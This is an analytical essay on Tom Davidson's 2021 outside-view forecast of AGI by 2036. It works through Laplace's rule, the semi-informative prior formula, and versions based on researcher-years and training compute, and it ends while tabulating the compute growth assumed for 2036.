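# Did the 2021 outside-view forecasts of AGI give too little weight to the growth of training compute?

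## The 2021 forecasts and the rule behind them

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) assign probabilities to the dates by which software might do the intellectual work that people do. Many forecasters look at what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and what they still lack. Others set the technology aside and ask how long ambitious projects have usually taken. Tom Davidson used this second approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and estimated a chance of about 8% that AGI will exist by the end of 2036.

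Davidson allowed for growth in the computing power used to train AI systems, but this raised his estimate only modestly, and that computing power then grew far faster than he had assumed. Whether he gave it too little weight is still open to dispute, because his estimate could be low for several reasons. He may have underestimated how fast computing power would grow, which is easy to fix by replacing the input. His formula may respond so weakly to computing power that even a correct forecast of it would have changed the estimate little, in which case the formula itself needs replacing. Or the estimate may be low because he deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do and offered 8% as a starting point for people to revise with that evidence. Leaving it out is a mistake only if someone then treats the result as a final view.

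Davidson defines AGI as a computer program, or a collection of narrower ones, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had the largest training run in Davidson's data, at around 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute varies so much that people compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, is two orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's. An outside view, a term Davidson takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is a forecast based on how comparable undertakings have gone, without details of how this one might succeed.

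### A forecaster in isolation since 1956

Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting from which most people date the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how many researcher-years have gone into AI, how much computing power researchers have used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. The person hears nothing about chess programs or language models. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year.

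The isolated forecaster knows that scientific fields have a good record of eventually building what they set out to build, that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and that AGI would have an enormous effect on society. The forecaster may not use the achievements of AI research, guesses about what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come, or AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive.

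The forecaster's isolation is not quite complete. In 1956 nobody could know whether AI would become a serious science or a passing fad within computing. Davidson concedes this in a note, and assumes the forecaster already knows that AI will grow into a serious field that keeps AGI as a central aim. This hindsight presumably raises the estimate, since a forecaster who had to allow for the field's collapse would have started lower.

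His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it did not exist at the end of 2020, and 20% by 2100. The inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. He considers both ends of these ranges quite extreme, because each combines several cautious or several aggressive choices. These numbers are degrees of belief that he thinks reasonable, and he expects other people using the same method to reach different ones. According to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the report by the research group Epoch AI, the central estimate reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% sometime after 2100.

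The 2036 date comes from Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who wrote in 2016 that he gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Transformative AI is related to Davidson's AGI but defined differently, so the two forecasts are only loosely comparable. Davidson's 8% is slightly below Karnofsky's figure, which is well within Davidson's range. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it, and her probabilities for the coming decades were slightly higher than Davidson's. The 8% was therefore slightly low within Open Philanthropy in 2021.

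### Laplace's rule of succession

The method grew out of a question posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: how confident should you be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far? He assumed that each day has the same unknown probability of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of this probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

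If each calendar year since 1956 counts as a trial, meaning an occasion on which researchers might have built AGI, there had been 64 trials by the end of 2020, all of them failures. The two imaginary years bring the total to one success in 66 observations, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of another failure is 65/66 in 2021, 66/67 in 2022, and so on up to 2036. Multiplying these sixteen fractions gives 65/81, or about 80%, because nearly everything cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

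Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule gives implausible results for 1956. Laplace's rule starts by giving the first trial a one-half probability of success, so people at the Dartmouth meeting would have had to expect AGI within a year at even odds, and within ten years with probability 10/11, or 91%. A forecaster in 1956 already knew that highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far. Davidson also wants to include the doubt a sensible person would have had before anyone tried, which lowers both the early and the later probabilities.

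The rule's forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Trial length hardly affects the forecast that Davidson cares about, because that forecast comes after 64 years of failure. Counting in months instead of years moves the 2036 figure only from 19.8% to 20.0%. But the rule gives the first trial a one-half chance of success whether it lasts a month, a year or a decade, so that one half cannot be a belief about AI.

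Davidson illustrates the fault in Laplace's rule with a new building that has stood for a month, which the rule suggests will stand for about another month. *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a page on a personal wiki, disputes this, replying that the estimate goes wrong because we know about other buildings. Someone who had never seen a building would also be wrong, but reasonably so, given how little they knew. The disagreement is therefore about whether past technologies tell us anything about AGI. If you think they don't, Laplace's 20% becomes somewhat more credible. But that position is hard to hold consistently, because it also requires accepting the rule's 91% for 1966, and even a slight knowledge of research is enough to find that too high.

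Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen applied the rule to AGI before Davidson did, in a 2013 working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on AI risk, announced in *New Paper*. They forecast when people will have a clear idea of how much work remains, which they compared to an aeroplane beginning to taxi rather than taking off. For this "time to taxi" they favoured a Pareto distribution, the long-tailed curve that Laplace's rule turns into when the trials become very short. Under this distribution, waiting time scales with time already waited, so the chance of success in the next 20 years after 20 fruitless years equals the chance in the next 30 after 30 fruitless years. Davidson thinks this is reasonable once an effort has gone on much longer than anyone expected. He thinks it is absurd near the beginning, since it would make the second year of AI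 research as promising as its fourth, fifth and sixth decades combined would be after thirty years of failure.

Statisticians had generalised Laplace's assumption long before Davidson, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had devised a prior that matches Davidson's formula in its simplest case. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum had informally applied Laplace's rule to AI. Davidson's addition was to treat the starting date and the unit of effort as choices open to argument.

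### The general formula

Davidson replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs. He calls the result a semi-informative prior when common sense and comparable cases guide the choice of the input values.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first trial. Davidson writes it as 1/N, and Laplace's value is 1/2. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, usually 1956. The trial definition specifies one unit of effort, which is a calendar year in the simplest version and is based on growth in researcher-years or training compute in others.

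After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

where p is the true but unknown chance of success per trial and E(p) is one's average estimate of it. The formula comes from the same counting of imaginary and real observations as before. Begin with v imaginary successes among v × N imaginary trials, so that successes make up a fraction 1/N. Add n real failures. Successes now make up v out of v × N + n, and dividing top and bottom by v gives the formula. Setting N = 2, v = 1 and n = 64 recovers Laplace's 1/66.

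In the denominator, N measures how hard AGI looked before anybody tried, and n/v measures how much harder the failures have made it look. Davidson prefers to specify virtual successes rather than the total number of imaginary observations because using the total would mix these two quantities.

His central value for the calendar-year version is a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. For 2021 the formula gives 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of sixteen more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or 95.8%. The remaining 4.2% is the chance of AGI by 2036. (Epoch AI's explanation gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability. That is a slip, since 1/300 is about 0.3%, and the 4% is what follows from it for 2036.)

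With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials. A forecaster who started at 1/300 in 1956 would therefore have given AGI even odds of arriving within 299 years. After 64 failures, the calendar-year version gives even odds of AGI within 363 years of the end of 2020, which is in the late 24th century.

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking how much a run of failures should reasonably lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose someone starts by giving each year a 1/100 chance, and 50 years pass without success. With 0.1 virtual successes the estimate falls to 1/600, which seems far too large a drop, because 50 years of failure are not very surprising at those odds. With 10 virtual successes it falls only to 1/105, and to 1/110 after a full century of failure, which seems too small a change. He prefers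 values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 raises the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

The start date matters about as little. Counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's, gives 4.8%. Counting from 1945, the year of the first digital computer, gives 4.1%. A start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt at AGI equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast returns to about 3%.

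Commenting on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials. This is right as a description of research, since nobody runs one self-contained attempt at AGI per year, each with the same odds. But Davidson's method does not need the trials to be real. Its inputs amount to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take. One can state that belief directly, as "a 25% chance within the first hundred years", and work back to a first-trial probability of 1/300. The objection therefore applies to the vocabulary more than to the forecast, though it does suggest that the hundred-year form is the better one to debate.

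A related concern is that the formula's curve makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI, which is implausible because many things would have had to come together first. Davidson tests how much this matters with a model in which AGI consists of several independent achievements, each with its own prior. He keeps the chance of success within a hundred years the same and assumes only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the model shifts probability from early years to later ones. From this and similar checks he concludes that no reasonable change of curve would alter his result by more than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

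### Where the 1/300 comes from

In the calendar-year version, the forecast depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Such a field deserves more than a negligible chance of reaching a central aim within a century. A 3% chance implies a first-trial probability of about 1/3000. Davidson's central value of 1/300 matches a judgement that a serious field has about a 25% chance of reaching a goal like AGI in its first hundred years. An optimist who expects even odds within fifty years gets 1/50. His list of 11 includes only successes, so it overstates the odds, and Davidson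 intends the 25% figure to allow for that.

The other classes mostly set upper limits. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies with transformative potential. If the method gave each a high chance of success, it would predict many more transformative technologies than we would expect from history. Davidson expects that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of the ten will be developed within ten years, which caps the first-trial probability at 1/100. A stricter reading caps it at 1/300. He also considers how often a technology has transformed work and society as much as AGI might. He assumes that this has happened twice and that the chance of it happening in a given year rises with that year's technological progress. This gives an upper limit of 1/130, because AGI cannot be more likely than a transformative development of any kind.

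For the last class he uses mathematical conjectures. The research project AI Impacts had measured how long notable conjectures stay open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year. This class has the best data of the four but is, in his view, the least relevant, because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI.

From these arguments, which he calls "fairly weak", Davidson takes a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with some preference for the upper part. He says that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. He used no formula to combine the classes, and he put his effort into building the framework rather than collecting data. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality or cheaply turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the gap between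 the first conception of a technology and its realisation. Davidson did not work out what values these would imply. The ancient ambitions would surely lower the estimate, and a researcher with a different list could plausibly end up well outside his range.

One argument for the upper limit does not depend on any list. Suppose you start in 1956 with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and put the rest on some version of the rule. Each year without AGI is then partly evidence that it is impossible, and the evidence is stronger if the rule's first-trial probability is higher. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the belief in impossibility rises from 20% to 67% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 is 5.9% instead of 18%. With 1/100, the belief rises only to 29%, and the forecast is slightly higher, at 6.3%. Davidson finds it implausible that 64 years without AGI should nearly prove it impossible,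 and takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

Davidson picked his range in 2021, knowing that AGI had not arrived, and no choice of reference classes removes the problem this creates. The first-trial probability is supposed to describe belief before any failure, and the formula then lowers it to account for the 64 failures. If knowing about those failures had already lowered the probabilities he found reasonable, they count twice and the range is too low. The size of this effect is unknown, but it works against the effect of telling the isolated forecaster in advance that AI would become a serious field.

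### Why a low forecast needs a low start

People often argue that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon because researchers have tried for decades and failed. The formula shows how much these failures lower the probability. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next sixteen years is 16/(N + 15) before any failures and 16/(N + 79) after 64. The last column below gives Davidson's figures, and the other two follow from the same formula.

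| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 100 years, seen from 1956 | Chance in the first 16 years, seen from 1956 | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020 lower an optimist's forecast much more than a sceptic's. They reduce the forecast from Laplace's rule from 94% to 20%, and no first-trial probability, however high, gives more than 20% after those years. A sceptic who in 1956 gave AGI one chance in a thousand each year did not expect it by 2020, so its absence only lowers the yearly estimate from 1/1000 to 1/1064.

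The record of failure is therefore a good reason not to be highly confident in AGI within a few years, but it does little to support a forecast near 1%. Davidson estimates that failure alone can lower the probability of AGI by 2036 to somewhere under 5%, even if one counts the years of failure from antiquity. A much lower forecast requires having believed, before the field existed, that AGI would probably take many hundreds or thousands of years. One can defend that belief, but only with reasons other than the 64 years of failure.

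The calendar-year version alone gives 4%, half the headline figure. Davidson reached 8% by mixing it with the versions that count researcher-years and training compute, giving each of the three an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight on the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. Since the calendar-year version gives 4% and the impossibility case gives zero, the rest of the 8% comes from the versions based on researchers and compute.

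## How researcher numbers and training compute entered the estimate

The calendar-year version treats 1957 and 2019 as equal attempts at AGI, although far more people worked on AI in 2019 and a dollar bought billions of times more computation. Davidson lets the isolated forecaster know both facts, so he built two more versions that use them. In one, a trial is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI. In the other, a trial is a 1% rise in the most compute anyone has used to train an AI system. He kept the rest of the method, including the single virtual success and, in most cases, the 1956 start.

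With one virtual success, the same fraction gives the forecast in every version:

chance of AGI = effort to come / (effort for even odds + effort so far + effort to come)

The effort for even odds is the amount a forecaster at the start would have thought gave a 50% chance of AGI. For calendar years, the fraction is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), which gives the 4.2% found earlier. The other two versions use the same three quantities in different units.

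### Researcher-years

Davidson treated each percentage increase in research effort as a trial, rather than each researcher-year. Because AI research has been growing exponentially, counting researcher-years would put nearly all the probability of AGI into one or two orders of magnitude of effort, a window of about twenty years. Someone who has little idea how hard AGI is has no reason to favour such a window. Counting researcher-years would also leave a forecaster as confident as ever about the following year, even after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure. Percentage steps avoid both problems because they spread the probability over many orders of magnitude.

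He also had a theoretical reason for percentage steps. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described how research produces technological progress with the equation

dA/dt = δLA^φ

where A is the level of technology (here, of AI), L is the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make the next ones easier. If it is negative, they make the next ones harder, perhaps because people find the easy ideas first. Jones argued that φ must be below 1. Otherwise a growing number of researchers would have made technology grow faster and faster during the twentieth century, when in fact the number of researchers rose exponentially and technology grew at a roughly steady rate.

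If you divide both sides by A^φ and integrate over time, you get A = kR^m, where R is the total number of researcher-years so far, k is a constant and m is 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% rise in R therefore raises A by the same percentage. With φ at 0.5, for instance, m is 2, and 1% more researcher-years brings about 2% better technology. Davidson assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in total researcher-years is also equally likely to produce it.

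The assumption most open to criticism is that equal percentage improvements are equally promising. For example, it makes going from one thousand to two thousand researcher-years as likely to produce AGI as going from one million to two million. Davidson defends it with his sense that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress. This is reasonable but thin support, and the compute version of the estimate uses the same assumption.

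He still needed a chance of success for the first 1% rise. He derived it from the calendar-year estimate of 1/300 rather than from the number of researcher-years other ambitious technologies took. The 1/300 estimate was based on research fields in general, which usually grow. He therefore assumed that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014 in data from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. He then set the chance of success for the first 1% rise so that a field growing at 4.3% gets exactly the calendar-year forecast, and a field growing faster gets a higher one.

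To measure the growth of AI research, Davidson preferred the 2019 edition of the AI Index, an annual statistical survey, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by 11.4% a year over twenty years. At 11% growth, one year contains as many 1% steps as about two and a half years at 4.3%. The sixteen years to 2036 then count as 40 years at 4.3% growth, and the 64 years since 1956 count as 159. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure.

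Fast growth raises the forecast by less than one might expect because it adds past failures as well as future trials. If AI research had always grown at the same rate, the forecast could not exceed the 20% cap of the calendar-year version, however high that rate was. Growth had probably been less steady, but Davidson found that assuming slower growth before 2020 changes the forecast little. Slower past growth leaves fewer failures, but the total also rises more slowly after 2020, because a surge of new researchers takes years to show in an accumulated total.

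The two growth rates are the weakest part of the estimate. None of Davidson's sources tracked the number of AI researchers directly, and his substitutes, which include conference attendance and publication counts, imply growth of anywhere from 3% to 21% a year. Those extremes give forecasts of 3.2% and 11%. The other rate, 4.3%, is for American research as a whole, where a few large, slow-growing fields have a large influence on the average, and Davidson concedes that smaller fields may typically grow faster. Ideally he would have used the growth of the particular fields from which he drew his 1/300, but he did not have that data. With 8.6%, the upper end of the individual fields in the same data as the 4.3%, the forecast falls from 8% to 5.1%. Most of the increase from researchers therefore depends on comparing AI with all of American science.

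A reader of *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the introduction, pointed out that the prior should also apply to other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or a set of treatments that outpaces ageing. The calendar-year version would give 4% to any of these with the same starting point. The researcher version gives them different probabilities depending on how fast their fields are growing.

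It also concentrates probability in periods of fast growth, so Davidson described the probabilities for the next few decades as "heightened" in a summary for Open Philanthropy. Such growth has to end, since at 12.9% a year there would be about 360 million AI researchers by 2100, around 5% of today's world population. If their number then stayed constant, new trials would become very rare, and even a million years later there would be a 28% chance that nobody had built AGI.

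### The exchange rate between research and compute

For the compute version, Davidson uses the same model with the number of researchers replaced by the rate at which the largest training run is growing. Writing C for the compute in the largest run so far, it becomes

dA/dt = δ(dC/dt)A^φ

A 1% rise in C then has a constant chance of producing AGI, for the same reasons as before. Under this definition, progress comes only when somebody trains a system with more compute than anyone has used before. Davidson would have preferred to use the total compute used in AI research, but this is harder to measure and forecast. Epoch AI points out that the definition implicitly makes training compute a key driver of progress, which Davidson treats as a hypothesis worth exploring.

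We have no list of historical technologies that shows the chance of success per 1% increase in training compute, so Davidson borrows again, this time from the researcher version. He defines an exchange rate X, where one doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest training run. If X is large, a doubling of compute adds little compared with a doubling of researcher-years.

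Davidson's estimate of X comes from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score on the test 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, their total doubled roughly once in that time. One doubling of research then achieved as much as five and a half doublings of compute, so X is about 5.5. Davidson uses 5 as his central value and also tries 1 and 10.

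Davidson argues that compute could have driven recent progress in AI even if X is 5, because compute doubled so many times that the total effect could be large even if each doubling achieved little.

The evidence for X is one benchmark over one period, so the estimate of 5.5 could be too low or too high. It may be too low because the benchmark measures efficiency on an old task, which leaves out the new architectures that researchers also invent. It may be too high because it assumes that research grew by only 11% a year, while attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. If total researcher-years had grown that fast, they would have doubled nearly twice in seven years, and X would be about 2.8. Davidson admits that, strictly, the isolated forecaster should know nothing about ImageNet, but imagines giving the forecaster this one result as a basis for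 estimating X, which they would otherwise have to guess.

### A short form for the compute forecast

At 4.3% annual growth, total researcher-years rise by a factor of about 300,000, or 5.47 orders of magnitude, over the 299 years that correspond to even odds. With X at 5, the equivalent rise in compute is five times as many orders of magnitude, or 27.3.

Davidson starts counting from a training run costing one dollar at 1956 prices. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 had cost around $4.6 million, which is another 6.7 orders of magnitude above one dollar. Researchers had therefore gone through 17.7 orders of magnitude without building AGI. Adding this to the 27.3 gives 45, so if the largest training run grows by D more orders of magnitude after 2020,

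chance of AGI = D / (45 + D)

Davidson assumes that the price of compute falls another two orders of magnitude by 2036, and considers two levels of spending on the largest training run. At $100 million, D is 3.3 and the formula gives 6.9%. At $100 billion, D is 6.3 and the formula gives 12%. The formula reproduces the figures in a note to his report, though his table has 7.0% and 13%.

| Exchange rate X | Orders of magnitude for even odds, from 1956 | 2036, low spending ($100 million) | 2036, high spending ($100 billion) |
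| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 27.3 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 54.7 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

With X at 10 and low spending, the compute version gives almost the same forecast as the calendar-year version, so a 2000-fold increase in training compute would barely change the forecast. Faster research growth implies an X of 2.8, and the two forecasts would then be about 9% and 16%.

In this formula, the forecast depends only weakly on compute. The first extra order of magnitude adds 2.2 percentage points, and each later one adds slightly less. Using a thousand times as much compute in the largest run raises the chance of AGI from 7% to only 12% or 13%. The increase is small because of the 45 in the denominator, most of which comes from the 27.3. Davidson got the 27.3 by applying two conversion rates to a judgement about calendar years, and he made no separate judgement about how much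 compute AGI might need. Knowing the exact future growth of training compute in 2021 would have changed this version's forecast by only a few points.

Compute has a proportionally much larger effect on sceptics' forecasts. With a first-trial probability of 1/3000, the forecast for 2036 is 0.5% using calendar years but 8.1% using the compute version with X at 1 and high spending. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, it rises from 12% to 26%. Past failures barely lower a sceptic's forecast, so nearly all the additional trials raise it.

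### Starting points taken from biology

Davidson also used estimates of how much computation produced human intelligence to set the first-trial probability for compute, instead of deriving it from the calendar-year figure. He acknowledges that these "biological hypotheses" depart from the spirit of an outside view and that he does not literally believe any of them. He included them because they led to broadly similar conclusions.

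Joe Carlsmith, another of Davidson's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that matching the human brain takes around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty. Running a brain-sized program for two weeks, which Davidson takes as the minimum time needed to debug an AGI, uses about 10²¹ FLOP. Ajeya Cotra had estimated that all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP.

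His lifetime-learning version gives even odds of AGI by the time a training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, and counts failures from 1956. His evolutionary version gives even odds by 10⁴¹ FLOP, but counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP, since nobody could have built and tested AGI with less. The log-uniform version also begins at 10²¹ but drops the succession formula. It assigns 4% probability to each of the twenty orders of magnitude up to 10⁴¹, and the remaining 20% to AGI needing more. GPT-3's training compute had already passed the first two and a half orders of magnitude without producing AGI, which raises the probability for each remaining one to about 4.5%.

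| Compute rule | Failures count from | Even odds of AGI, as first judged | 2036, low spending | 2036, high spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | one dollar of compute in 1956 | about 10³³ FLOP | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime learning | one dollar of compute in 1956 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary | 10²¹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10²¹ FLOP | about 10³³ FLOP | 15% | 29% |

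The lifetime-learning version needs by far the least compute for even odds, yet it surprisingly gives a lower forecast than the evolutionary version, which needs 10¹⁷ times as much. GPT-3's training used almost 10²⁴ FLOP, so nearly all the effort that was supposed to give even odds had already failed, which lowered the lifetime-learning forecast. The evolutionary version starts so late that only two and a half orders of magnitude of compute count as failures. These forecasts therefore depend more on when researchers began making serious attempts than on how much compute AGI requires.

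Davidson rejected one combination as too confident. It counts failures from 10²¹ FLOP and, based on a speculative analogy with the brain, assumes a 50% chance that AGI arrives within the next three orders of magnitude, by 10²⁴ FLOP. This gives a 30% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036. He may well have been right to exclude it, but the exclusion was a judgement about what the analogy could support, and it removed the compute rule with the highest forecasts.

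The log-uniform version exists because the succession formula does not work with an end point, an amount of compute by which a forecaster is confident that AGI will exist. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. The formula's distribution has such a long tail that leaving only 10% of the probability above 10⁴⁰ puts more than half of the total below 10²³. At 95% confidence, more than half falls below 10²¹. Davidson therefore puts the probability of AGI by 10⁴¹ FLOP at only 50% in the evolutionary version, and recommends a log-uniform distribution to anyone who has an end point.

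Without an end point, the exchange-rate version gives absurdly low probabilities for very large training runs. D/(45 + D) reaches one half only when D is 45, at about 3 × 10⁶⁸ FLOP, or some 10²⁷ times Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. For a run that matches evolution, it gives a 28% chance of AGI. Anyone who accepts even a rough upper limit on the compute required should expect more from each order of magnitude than this rule allows, though one could still defend the rule for an isolated forecaster who is not supposed to know anything about evolution. In the log-uniform version, each order of magnitude adds about 4.5 points, twice as many as in the exchange-rate version, and the amount does not shrink as compute grows.

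Davidson gave equal weight to the four compute rules and to the two levels of spending. The average is 11% at low spending and 20% at high spending, or about 15% overall. Two of the four rules have a late start, so a late start gets half the weight for compute. He chose this because he finds it plausible that, if compute is what drives AI progress, nobody had a chance of building AGI before they could afford to run a brain-sized program. With 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1, the failures count for more and the average falls to 14%.

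### The central mixture

Researcher and compute trials use more information, but they involve more speculation, especially the compute trials. Davidson found these considerations about equally strong, so he gave all three types of trial the same initial weight of 30%. Of the 30% for compute, he put 15% on the evolutionary version and the rest on versions that count from 1956. He assumed the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion, between his low and high figures.

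He then adjusted the weights for the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. He had first thought it might be better to leave them fixed, but changed his mind after working through an example in which a coin toss decides whether a red button makes a popping sound 80% of the time or 1% of the time. If you press it once and hear nothing, you should think it much more likely that you have the 1% button, and that a pop is less likely on the next press. Someone who kept the even odds would make inconsistent predictions and could be led into a series of bets that was certain to lose money. In the same way, each version loses weight in proportion to the chance it had given to AGI by 2020.

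The table below shows this calculation, assuming the remaining 15% for compute is split into 10% for the exchange-rate version with X at 5 and 5% for the lifetime-learning version. Reversing the split changes the total by less than a tenth of a point.

| Version | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Points added to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
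| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 25.7% | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Compute, X = 5 | 10% | 61% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 0.7 |
| Compute, lifetime learning | 5% | 51% | 3.3% | 10.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, evolutionary | 15% | 89% | 17.5% | 16.2% | 2.8 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13.1% | 0% | 0 |

The total is 7.3%, which matches one of Davidson's notes. His concluding table has 7.5%, and his headline rounds the result to about 8%. More than a third of the total comes from the evolutionary version, which began with 15% of the weight and he describes as highly speculative.

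Reweighting changes the central result by only about 0.2 points, but it matters more for rules that respond strongly to compute. In one test, Davidson gave equal weight to calendar years and to the compute version with X at 1, under high spending. With fixed weights the forecast was 13%. But the compute version had implied about a three-quarters chance of AGI by 2020, so its weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the forecast fell to 8.3%. Except in versions with a late start, a rule that responds strongly to future growth in compute also loses much of its weight because of the growth since 1956.

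Taking researchers into account raised the 2036 forecast from 4.2% to 8%, and taking compute into account instead raised it to 15%. The mixed forecast, also 8%, is about twice the 3.7% that calendar years would have given on their own with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Epoch AI considers these upward adjustments, along with the choice of reference classes, the most important part of the framework. If compute's 30% weight in the mixture is divided equally between calendar years and researcher-years, the forecast is 5.1%, so compute accounts for about two percentage points of the increase.

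Averaging the versions may also understate the effect of two inputs growing together. Each version counts trials using a single input, and the average reflects uncertainty about which input matters. If research and compute both contribute, their trials should be added together. Davidson lists a joint definition of this kind as future work. One can approximate it by converting compute into researcher-years at X = 5 and keeping everything else the same, including the $1 billion run. This gives about a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 8% for researchers alone and 9% for compute alone. The 12% is probably somewhat too high, because equipment also improved in other fields and the starting estimate of 1/300 already reflects that.

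The amount of compute Davidson expected for 2036 hardly affects the mixture as he built it. The result is 6.5% with a $100 million run and 8.7% with a $100 billion run.

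## The input growth assumed in 2021 and the growth that followed

Davidson forecast training compute in dollars, as the cost of the largest training run in 2036. Converting that cost into FLOP shows how much growth he expected. At GPT-3's price, a dollar bought about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 2020. If the price fell a hundredfold by 2036, as he assumed, a dollar would buy about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a $100 million run would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

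The table covers Davidson's low and high spending levels, which he called conservative and aggressive, and the $1 billion used in the central mixture. He fixed only the end points, so the yearly rates and the 2025 levels are interpolations that spread the growth evenly over sixteen years. Someone who expected fast growth followed by slow growth would have had higher levels for 2025 and the same levels for 2036.

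| Scenario | Cost of largest run, 2036 | Its compute | Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending per year | Compute in 2025 on a steady path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Central | $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
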